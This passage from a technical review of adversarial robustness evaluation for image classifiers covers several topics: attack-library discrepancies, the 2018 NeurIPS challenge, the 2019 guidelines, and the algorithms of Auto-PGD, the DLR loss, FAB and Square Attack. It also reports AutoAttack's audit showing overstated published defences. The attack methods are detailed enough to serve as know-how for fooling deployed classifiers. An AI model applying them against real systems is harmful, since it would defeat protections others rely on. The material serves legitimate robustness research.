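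For anyone measuring robustness, the more important question is whether the same attack gives the same result in each of them. Often it does not. Cinà and colleagues gave every implementation at most 2,000 passes through the network, forward and backward passes together, and kept its default settings wherever possible. They then scored how close it came to the best result that any of the attacks had achieved on each image:

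$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on clean images and $A$ is the area under the accuracy curve for the attack. $A^{*}$ is the same area for the best results combined, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit at which those combined results bring accuracy to zero. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known perturbation on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$.

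Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the l1 norm with its inventors' code and about 26% with ART's. The gap arose because ART by default starts the attack from five random points, instead of the original code's one, and used up its passes before trying small perturbations. With an unlimited budget, the extra restarts would do no harm and might help, so the low score is due more to ART's defaults than to its programming.

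On ImageNet under l-infinity, the inventors' own code scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. AdvLib's version by default uses a loss based on differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame libraries that rewrite attacks without validating them against the original code, but in this case a faithful copy would have been a weaker attack than AdvLib's version.

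In AttackBench's ranking, Foolbox's basic iterative method came third among l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, with 94.6%, but its DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge attacks were among the worst. AdvLib and the original code did best overall. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed co-wrote both AttackBench and AdvLib, but the benchmark's code is public, so anyone can rerun it.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found the same flaw in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used Python libraries. PGD can find an image that the model misclassifies and then move on to one that it classifies correctly. All four libraries returned the last image of the run, so in such cases the earlier success was missed and the model was counted as having resisted the attack. The 2017 version of Foolbox recorded the smallest successful perturbation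 found during an attack, but the rewrite apparently lost that safeguard.

### Maintenance in 2025 and 2026

Foolbox still works and people still use it, but development has nearly stopped. The latest release, 3.3.4, dates from early 2024. According to Safety CLI, it added a momentum attack and a wrapper for expectation over transformation, which averages over random draws so that gradient attacks can work against randomised defences. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no change to the repository since April 2024. Someone pushed code in December 2025, but no release followed. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page listed no commits, issues or pull requests for the previous year, and 13,827 downloads for the previous month.

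According to PyPI, the newest version of Foolbox is 3.3.4, and the developers test against PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both several years old. Because the library is frozen, results from 2024 and 2026 come from the same code, which helps reproducibility but also leaves known faults in place. Cinà and colleagues reported that one of Foolbox's l0 attacks crashes, and no release has since fixed it. Conda-forge, another common source of Python packages, offers only version 3.3.1, which lacks a later fix to HopSkipJumpAttack.

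### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

In 2018 the Foolbox developers tried another way to get defences tested properly, by having other people attack them. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber et al., 2018) sets out the rules of a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Nicolas Papernot, a CleverHans developer, co-organised the competition. In a similar contest the year before, attackers could not query the target models and had to submit images that might fool any model, which are much easier to defend against.

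The 2018 contest had separate tracks for robust models, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks, all on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. For each test image, an attack could query a model up to 1,000 times and received only the predicted class. The organisers supplied baseline attacks, including a shortened Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, which resets pixel values one by one to those of the original image. Foolbox contains reference code for both.

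The score followed Foolbox's idea of robustness. For each image, the organisers took the smallest l2 perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found, and a model's score was the median over all images. They re-ranked the entries regularly so that entrants could adapt their attacks and models to one another's. The rules required models to give the same answer to the same image every time, which ruled out random noise as a defence, and barred them from storing earlier queries. If a model produced an error on a valid image, that image counted as adversarial.

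More than 60 teams took part, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track. Most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains on adversarial examples made with several other networks. The winning defence was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduces. Among roughly 2,000 submissions, it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation size. The contest ranked models against attackers who could adapt, which few papers had done. But 1,000 queries is a tiny fraction of what the full Boundary Attack needs, so the winning distances are probably well above the true minimum.

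### The 2019 guidelines and why they were not enough

Brendel and Rauber then joined researchers from Google Brain and MIT to set out what a sound evaluation requires. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a precise threat model and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The most important part of a defence paper should be a serious attempt to break the defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that specific defence. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. This limits what any attack library can do, because a library makes it easy to run attacks at those default settings.

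The guidelines also list checks that catch a broken attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- A larger limit should never lower the success rate.
- At an l-infinity limit of 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.
- Random noise, with 10,000 or more tries per image, should succeed less often than a white-box attack.

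Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defences as attacking them.

They warned readers not to follow the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one. They also counted only one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten proposing new ones, so other researchers were unlikely to notice soon if an author skipped the hard parts.

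Researchers later found 13 defences published after the guidelines whose evaluations had again overstated robustness. Pintor and colleagues say that most authors had neglected the advice because it is hard to apply, and that even an evaluation that follows it can overstate robustness. They therefore automate what they can with six indicators that inspect an attack while it runs. One flags an attack if the last image does not fool the model but an earlier one did, which catches the flaw in the four libraries. Another flags an attack if the best loss so far still improved by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps, a sign that the attack stopped too early. A third changes the image very slightly 100 times and checks whether the loss varies by 10% or more, in which case the gradient is probably of little use.

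Most of these failures have routine fixes, such as adding steps or keeping the best image. But if the attack ignores part of the defence or gets stuck in a flat region of the loss, someone has to design a new loss for that model, which Pintor and colleagues concede they cannot easily automate.

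## Auto-PGD: a gradient attack without a step size to tune

Croce and Hein automated two of the choices that make PGD unreliable, the step size and the loss. Hein had already seen how much the step size matters in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote. The team trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits. Under PGD at the usual settings, 40 iterations with a step size of 2.55 on the 255-point brightness scale, the network's accuracy was 70.6%. With 200 iterations and a step size of 50, accuracy fell to 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts brought it down to 5.0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

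Mosbach and colleagues advised evaluators to search exhaustively over the attack settings for every model, but few do. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, requires the user to choose only the number of iterations.

### What a fixed step costs

Under an l-infinity limit, PGD moves every pixel value by the full step at each iteration, even when the value is already close to its best position. Suppose the loss is highest when one value is 3 brightness steps above the original, and the attack moves in steps of 2. The value's offset from the original goes 0, 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. A smaller step would get closer to 3, but it needs more iterations to cross the allowed range and gets stuck more easily at a nearby local maximum.

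Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations, except with the smallest step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. Most of the iterations were wasted, so the number reported in a paper is a poor measure of the attack's strength. PGD also uses the same step size whether it runs for 20 iterations or 1,000, and it doesn't check whether the loss is still rising.

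### The algorithm

Auto-PGD starts with steps large enough to range over the whole allowed set and shrinks them when progress stalls. With $\eta$ for the current step size and $P_S$ for the projection onto the allowed set, each iteration computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

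The point $z$ is where ordinary PGD would go. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way to $z$ and adds a quarter of its previous move, a technique called momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, the first iteration may push a value up to +8. If the gradient then reverses, plain PGD with the same step size would move the value to −8. Auto-PGD moves it to 8 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = −2, so the earlier direction still has some influence.

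At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint did not halve the step, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises for three iterations and then drops back, 75% of the iterations succeed, so the first condition never applies even though the attack makes no progress. After each halving, Auto-PGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, so that it searches around the best candidate with smaller steps.

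The checkpoints are fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations, rounded up to whole iterations:

$$p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}$$

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before until it reaches the minimum of 0.06. For 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its starting step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 iterations raised the loss. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint through iteration 93, the step size falls from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

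With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the attack explores for ten times as long as with 100. In the tests on the four networks, a larger budget made the loss rise more slowly at first but end higher. Accuracy was lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. The momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the schedule are also parameters, but Croce and Hein used the same settings for every model.

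### Why large logits blind the attack

A better step size is no help when the gradient is zero, as it can be in a network with very large logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant $a$ changes none of the network's decisions, because the largest logit stays the largest, but it turns the probability of the correct class $y$ into

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-a(z_y - z_i)}}$$

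For a correctly classified image, every difference $z_y - z_i$ is positive, so $p_y$ approaches 1 as $a$ grows and the other probabilities approach 0. With logits of 30, 10 and 5, where the first class is correct, the runner-up gets a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces this to about 10⁻⁸⁷.

In exact arithmetic this would not harm an l-infinity attack, because the sign of a gradient does not depend on its length. But networks usually compute in single precision, a 32-bit format that rounds values near 10⁻⁸⁷ to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes exactly zero, and its sign is lost. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) had traced the failure of an earlier attack on distilled networks to the same cause, and dividing the logits by the distillation temperature restored the gradients.

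The CIFAR-10 network whose gradients Croce and Hein found to be almost all zeros came from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019). To test the effect of scale, Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. This change alone greatly lowered the measured accuracy. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) repeated the test with factors from a thousandth to a thousand and also found that accuracy under PGD changed markedly with the scale.

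Atzmon and colleagues had noticed the weakness themselves while revising their paper, and their much lower reported accuracy comes from an attack they then added on the margin between logits. They blamed large gradients at the decision boundary. This fits Croce and Hein's account, because logits that change steeply at the boundary are far apart a short distance from it. The training loss may also have contributed, since it depends only on which side of the boundary an image lies and how far away the boundary is, and so does not keep the logits small.

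### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

One way around the softmax is the Carlini-Wagner loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It still grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein objected that an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradients too. They divided it by another difference of logits and called the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

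$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. For logits of 30, 10 and 5, the loss is (10 − 30)/(30 − 5) = −0.8. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −200/250, which is also −0.8, and adding a constant to all three leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive when it does not.

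The denominator also changes which images the attack selects. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 30 and the attack raises the second logit from 10 to 20. If the third logit stays at 5, the loss is −10/25 = −0.4. If the third logit rises to 15, the loss is −10/15, or about −0.67, although the gap between the correct class and the runner-up is the same. The attack maximizes the loss, so it concentrates on one competing class.

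A targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

With the old denominator, an attack targeting the third-ranked class would have the same difference in the numerator and denominator, with opposite signs, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this, but means the targeted loss needs at least four classes. The attacker runs the attack once for each of several targets, usually the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

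On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. Part of that advantage may come from running it nine times per image, compared with five for the untargeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

How much the loss matters depends heavily on the defence. These are the accuracies, in per cent, that remained on four CIFAR-10 models after Auto-PGD with each loss:

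| Defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45 | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79 | 40 | 45 | 41 |
| Zhang and Xu | 69 | 64 | 49 | 38 |
| Wang and Zhang (weaker of two models) | 68 | 64 | 37 | 30 |

On the network whose logits were too large, the Carlini-Wagner loss did slightly better than DLR. Multiplying that loss by a positive constant does not change the sign of its gradient, so under an l-infinity limit large logits would make it fail only if the numbers became too large for the computer. The last two rows are better evidence for DLR, because the Carlini-Wagner loss improves only a little on cross-entropy there, while measured robustness is far lower with DLR. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the choice of loss hardly matters.

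Cross-entropy remains useful against defences that add randomness. Such a defence may correctly classify an image just past the decision boundary on the next run, but maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the confidence in the correct class after the first mistake. Croce and Hein therefore included Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR in AutoAttack.

### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

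Croce and Hein then compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 published models trained for l-infinity robustness. They ran six variants of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Each attack had five runs of 100 iterations. They repeated the comparison for each of the three untargeted losses.

Auto-PGD matched or beat the best of the six PGD variants on 32 models with cross-entropy (including two ties), 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding comparison, because finding the best variant for each model requires running all six. Auto-PGD's gains were often tiny. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 44.56% with cross-entropy, compared with 44.81% for the best PGD variant.

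Auto-PGD's larger benefit is protection against a badly chosen step size. With cross-entropy and no momentum, PGD reduced the accuracy of a defence by Mustafa and colleagues to 17.04% with a step size of ε/10 and to 4.39% with 2ε. On a defence by Chan and colleagues, the smaller step worked better, reducing accuracy to 1.89%, compared with 9.67% for the larger one. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 4.48% and 1.90%, within 0.1 percentage points of the better step size on each defence.

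With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did worse than a PGD variant on eleven models. The gap was less than 0.1 points on five of them and 2 to 7 points on the other six, where the better variant always used steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences in these six models distort the loss so badly that following the gradient is little use, and that PGD with such large steps works as a partly informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but halves it when progress is poor, which ends the random search on the models where it would have helped.

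Changing the loss often helped more than changing the step size. On Zhang and Xu's defence, the best PGD variant with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 62.52%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 49.40%. Neither change helps when the gradients carry no information, for instance because the network's output jumps instead of changing smoothly.

### Later tests and a disputed comparison

Researchers still use Auto-PGD in 2026, both for evaluation and, in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), to generate training examples. The one direct challenge to its advantage over PGD came from Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They pointed out that plain PGD chooses its next point from the current one alone, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same loop until its iterations run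 out. When that happens, they stop the attack or restart it from a new random point for the remaining iterations. They argue that the 2020 comparison was not completely fair, because PGD wasted iterations on such loops.

Doldo and colleagues compared PGD with jumps to Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR models. On four, PGD with jumps left accuracy between 7 and 12 points lower. On the other three, the attacks were within a point of each other, and Auto-PGD left lower accuracy on two. The large gaps are doubtful, because for one of those four models Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with the same loss and perturbation limit. The two papers nearly agree on plain PGD for that model (62.02% and 61.86%), so the problem probably lies in Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD run.

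The saving in computation is more convincing. On one model, Auto-PGD was about a percentage point stronger, but it used 2.9 million iterations on images it failed to fool, while PGD that stopped at the first loop used 208,299.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Auto-PGD had a small but consistent advantage over PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With 500 iterations each, Auto-PGD succeeded where PGD failed on 0.73% of all images in the dataset, while PGD succeeded where Auto-PGD failed on less than 0.03%.

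Their main criticism is that the cross-entropy loss can be high for an image that the network still classifies correctly. In one example, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class 20%. The loss is 1.196, but the attack has failed. In another version of the same image, the correct class has 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack has succeeded with a lower loss of 1.057. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer and a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one, but a loss in between can occur with either. An attack that only raises the loss can therefore move away from an adversarial example.

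Liu and colleagues' own attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the lower-ranked classes one after another so that a single wrong class gains. Across four defences on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 54.30% of images on average, 4.23 percentage points more than Auto-PGD. Much of that gain may come from the loss function rather than the search method. On one of the four defences, Auto-PGD succeeded on 49.37% of images, a Carlini-Wagner attack on 53.70% and the new attack on 54.43%. Liu and colleagues report that their attack performs comparably to the full AutoAttack, which also includes the targeted DLR loss, and that combining the two gives stronger results.

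## The four-attack ensemble and its audit of published defences

Auto-PGD needs useful gradients, which some defences don't provide. Croce and Hein therefore combined its two versions with two attacks that search in other ways. FAB looks for the smallest change to an input that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack uses no gradients. In 2020 they ran this combination, called AutoAttack, on dozens of published defences.

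### FAB: the nearest point across the boundary

PGD looks for any adversarial example within a fixed limit. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the closest one. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, started from the idea behind DeepFool. Near the current image they treat the network as linear, so the boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $l$ becomes a flat plane. Its distance from the current image is

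$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_y \rVert_q}$$

For an l-infinity attack, $q$ is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. If the two logits differ by 2 and that sum is 100, the plane is 0.02 away, or about five brightness steps. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Compute the distance for every wrong class and pick the nearest plane.
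2. Find the valid image on that plane closest to the current image, and the valid image on it closest to the original.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting the plane by a few per cent.
4. If the network now gets the image wrong, record it, go a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continue from there.

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image and doesn't steer its search towards the original, so it usually goes further than necessary. FAB steers towards the original through the averaging in step 3. The point nearest the original gets at most 10% of the weight on CIFAR-10, and less when the current image is already very close to the plane, because the flat approximation holds only near the current image. After the last iteration, three interpolation steps between the best adversarial example and the original take little compute and shorten the distance slightly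 more.

Multiplying all logits by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so FAB takes the same steps. Croce and Hein showed the benefit on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. PGD on the cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million brought that down to 12.9%, and a larger step size brought it to 2.5%. FAB brought it to 0.3% without either adjustment.

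Because FAB records the smallest change for each image, one run gives the robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds. PGD took 31,900 seconds for five limits, though skipping images that had already failed at a smaller limit could have saved some of that time. Averaged over the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, FAB reduced accuracy to 35.6% under l2 limits, compared with 44.9% for PGD, while under l-infinity limits the two were within a point of each other. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was stronger by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

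### Square Attack: random patches

Square Attack uses only the scores that a model outputs. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues based it on random search in *Square Attack* (2019). Random search is a simple optimisation method that proposes a random change and keeps it only if it helps. Here, a change helps if it reduces the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative.

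The l-infinity version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which every colour value is shifted up or down at random by the full limit, epsilon. Each iteration then picks a square at a random position. For each of the three colour channels, it draws a sign and sets every value inside the square to the original plus or minus epsilon accordingly. The attack therefore always uses nearly the whole permitted change and varies only where it is positive or negative.

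The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack the first ones cover 80% of the image, so their sides are 29 pixels long on a 32 by 32 image. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, and after the last of these halvings the sides are 4 pixels long.

Squares suit the attack because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters. An attacker changes a filter's output most by altering every pixel under it. Suppose the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filter is 3 by 3. A 6 by 6 square fully contains 16 filter positions, while a 3 by 12 strip contains only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that an approximate square is the best shape in general, and their measurements support this. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with other rectangles and 339 when it scattered the same number of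 altered pixels over the image.

On three undefended ImageNet networks with a perturbation limit of 0.05, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. The closest competitor needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries. Square Attack's median on one network was a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the images.

Masked gradients do not affect Square Attack. Mosbach and colleagues needed 10,000 restarts of PGD to reduce the robust accuracy of their logit-squeezing MNIST network to 5.0%. Square Attack reduced it to 2.6% in one run of up to 20,000 queries. It can also compete with gradient-based attacks on networks whose gradients are not masked. With 50 restarts, it lowered the lowest known robust accuracy of an MNIST network trained with TRADES from 93.33% to 92.58%, which is unusual for a black-box attack.

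### Fixed settings

AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to tune. The settings are the same for every dataset, model and norm:

| Attack | What it runs on each image | Models on which it alone fell below the published figure (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 21 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 45 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 39 |
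| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 17 |

The original FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted form uses only the plane between the correct class and one target, although any wrong answer still counts as a success. The targeted form was also stronger on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under the full ensemble was more than one percentage point lower than under the best single attack for only five of the 49 models, and never more than 2.2 points lower. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the audit, robust accuracy was 59.54% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss and 59.53% under the full ensemble, a difference of one image in 10,000.

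The greater benefit of the ensemble is that nobody has to know in advance which attack will work. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was within 12 points of the best attack on every model, but each of the other three attacks was more than 58 points behind on at least one.

### The audit of 49 models

Croce and Hein collected 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for l-infinity robustness and 6 for l2. They used the authors' networks where available and otherwise retrained the models with the authors' code. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below the published figure for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

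Most of the other drops were small. For 27 models the difference was less than five points, and some papers had tested only part of the test set, which by itself can move a result by a point or so. The large drops are another matter. Here are some of them, with the one exception in the last row (accuracy in per cent, on CIFAR-10):

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
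|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang, weaker model | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |

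Pang and colleagues' network is the one on which rescaling the logits made such a difference. They knew that cross-entropy was the wrong loss for attacking it, so they used their own, which gave a robust accuracy of 31.4%. That was a far better test than a standard PGD run, but the true figure is zero. When they added adversarial training, they published 55.0%, and the audit reduced this to 43.48%. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps slightly more than that, so training with the new loss added little or no robustness that the audit could detect.

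Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left Wang and Zhang's network at 69.62% accuracy, close to the 66.9% they had published, while both targeted attacks brought it below 30%. For four other CIFAR-10 models, including a second one by Wang and Zhang, the published figures are also within four points of the cross-entropy Auto-PGD results, and AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 23 to 32 points. The original evaluations of all five models probably relied on attacks with a similar loss, and running those attacks for longer would not have helped much.

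These overestimates also changed how the models ranked. By published figures, the two best CIFAR-10 models at the usual limit of 8/255 were Zhang and Xu's, with 68.7%, and the Wang and Zhang model in the table. Under AutoAttack they came 17th and 22nd out of 25, well behind plain adversarial training from 2017. The published figures would have badly misled a researcher choosing which idea to build on in early 2020.

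Xiao and colleagues' defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps as the input changes. FAB, which relies on a locally flat decision boundary, failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. Square Attack is not hindered by the jumps and did best. The results were nearly reversed for Chan and colleagues' defence, where Square Attack and FAB both did far worse than Auto-PGD.

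In the exception, a defence by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack falls short of the original evaluation by 0.03 points, or three images. They had attacked their own model with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations. So a careful evaluation was possible in 2019, but it took far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

### Peer review and upper bounds

Reviewers did not catch the errors. Of the 13 models that lost more than 10 points, 11 came from papers accepted at leading conferences such as ICLR, ICML and CVPR, and the other two came from submissions that ICLR had rejected. Nothing suggests bad faith. Croce and Hein found that even some authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines had evaluated their defences poorly, and they blame the lack of a test that works without tuning for each defence. A reviewer cannot tell from a table of PGD results whether a better attack would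 halve the numbers.

The audit doesn't give an error rate for the field, since several authors never replied or could not supply a model. It also cannot prove that the defences it did not break are robust, because each AutoAttack figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For Xiao and colleagues' defence, that bound was loose. AutoAttack gave 18.50%, but accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and 10 restarts.

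One MNIST network in the audit was trained so that a lower bound on its robust accuracy could be proved, and that bound was 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The other networks at the top of the audit had no such proof. The reason to trust their figures is that they use variants of adversarial training, and better attacks had so far lowered the robust accuracy of such networks by only a few points at a time. Croce and Hein therefore proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

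### Randomised defences

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. The standard attack settings don't suit these defences, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, used the untargeted losses, and had Square Attack accept a change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 passes. They averaged accuracy over five runs.

They tested six models from three papers, three of them at two different limits. All nine results were below the published ones, seven by more than 10 points and three by more than 25. The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.9%, was for a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that doubles as a generative model. (The published values for that family are approximate, because the paper gives them mostly as plots.)

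Cross-entropy Auto-PGD, the least reliable of the white-box attacks on deterministic models, was the most effective on randomized ones. It reduced accuracy on the Grathwohl model to 11.7%, while FAB reduced it only to 63.1%. FAB's adversarial points lie right on the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct classification.

### Ensembles built by search

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. Others have since tried to automate the choice or reduce the computation it requires. Composite Adversarial Attack, from 2021, uses a genetic algorithm to assemble chains in which each attack starts from the previous one's output. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) introduced a simpler method, AutoAE, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack, with a number of iterations,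 that fools the most additional images per iteration. For example, it would choose an attack that fools another 6% of images in 100 iterations over one that fools another 8% in 200.

Attacks added later mostly succeed on images where earlier ones already have, so each adds less. When gains diminish like this, greedy selection guarantees the ensemble at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible in the same number of iterations. This guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble, so the test on other models is more informative. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each on a single mid-ranked CIFAR-10 network, and ran them on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases the measured robust accuracy was lower than any known before.

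In 22 of those 29 cases, however, the improvement was less than 0.1 points. The largest improvement was 3.3 points. So for adversarially trained networks, this pool of attacks improved little on AutoAttack. The main gain is reduced computation, since AutoAE's ensembles use at most 1,000 iterations.

The usual complaint about AutoAttack is that it takes too much computation. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that it often takes longer to run than the model took to train. The paper proposes an attack that maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct one. This attack did better than other single attacks on top-ranked models, and the paper also combines it with existing attacks in two ensembles that need less computation than AutoAttack. But very large logits can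 make the gradient of this loss vanish, as they do for the cross-entropy. This rarely happens with top-ranked models, but it might with a new and untested defence.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) saves time by learning good starting directions for each model and stopping iterations on images where the model looks hard to fool.

The most thorough recent proposal is *Adversarial Frontiers* by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026). They object that AutoAttack measures accuracy at only one limit on the size of the change, uses the same amount of computation however much the user has available, and does not show how far its result is from the worst case. Their ensembles consist of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they yield a curve of accuracy at every limit. Croce and Hein called that curve the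 most interesting thing to measure when they introduced FAB.

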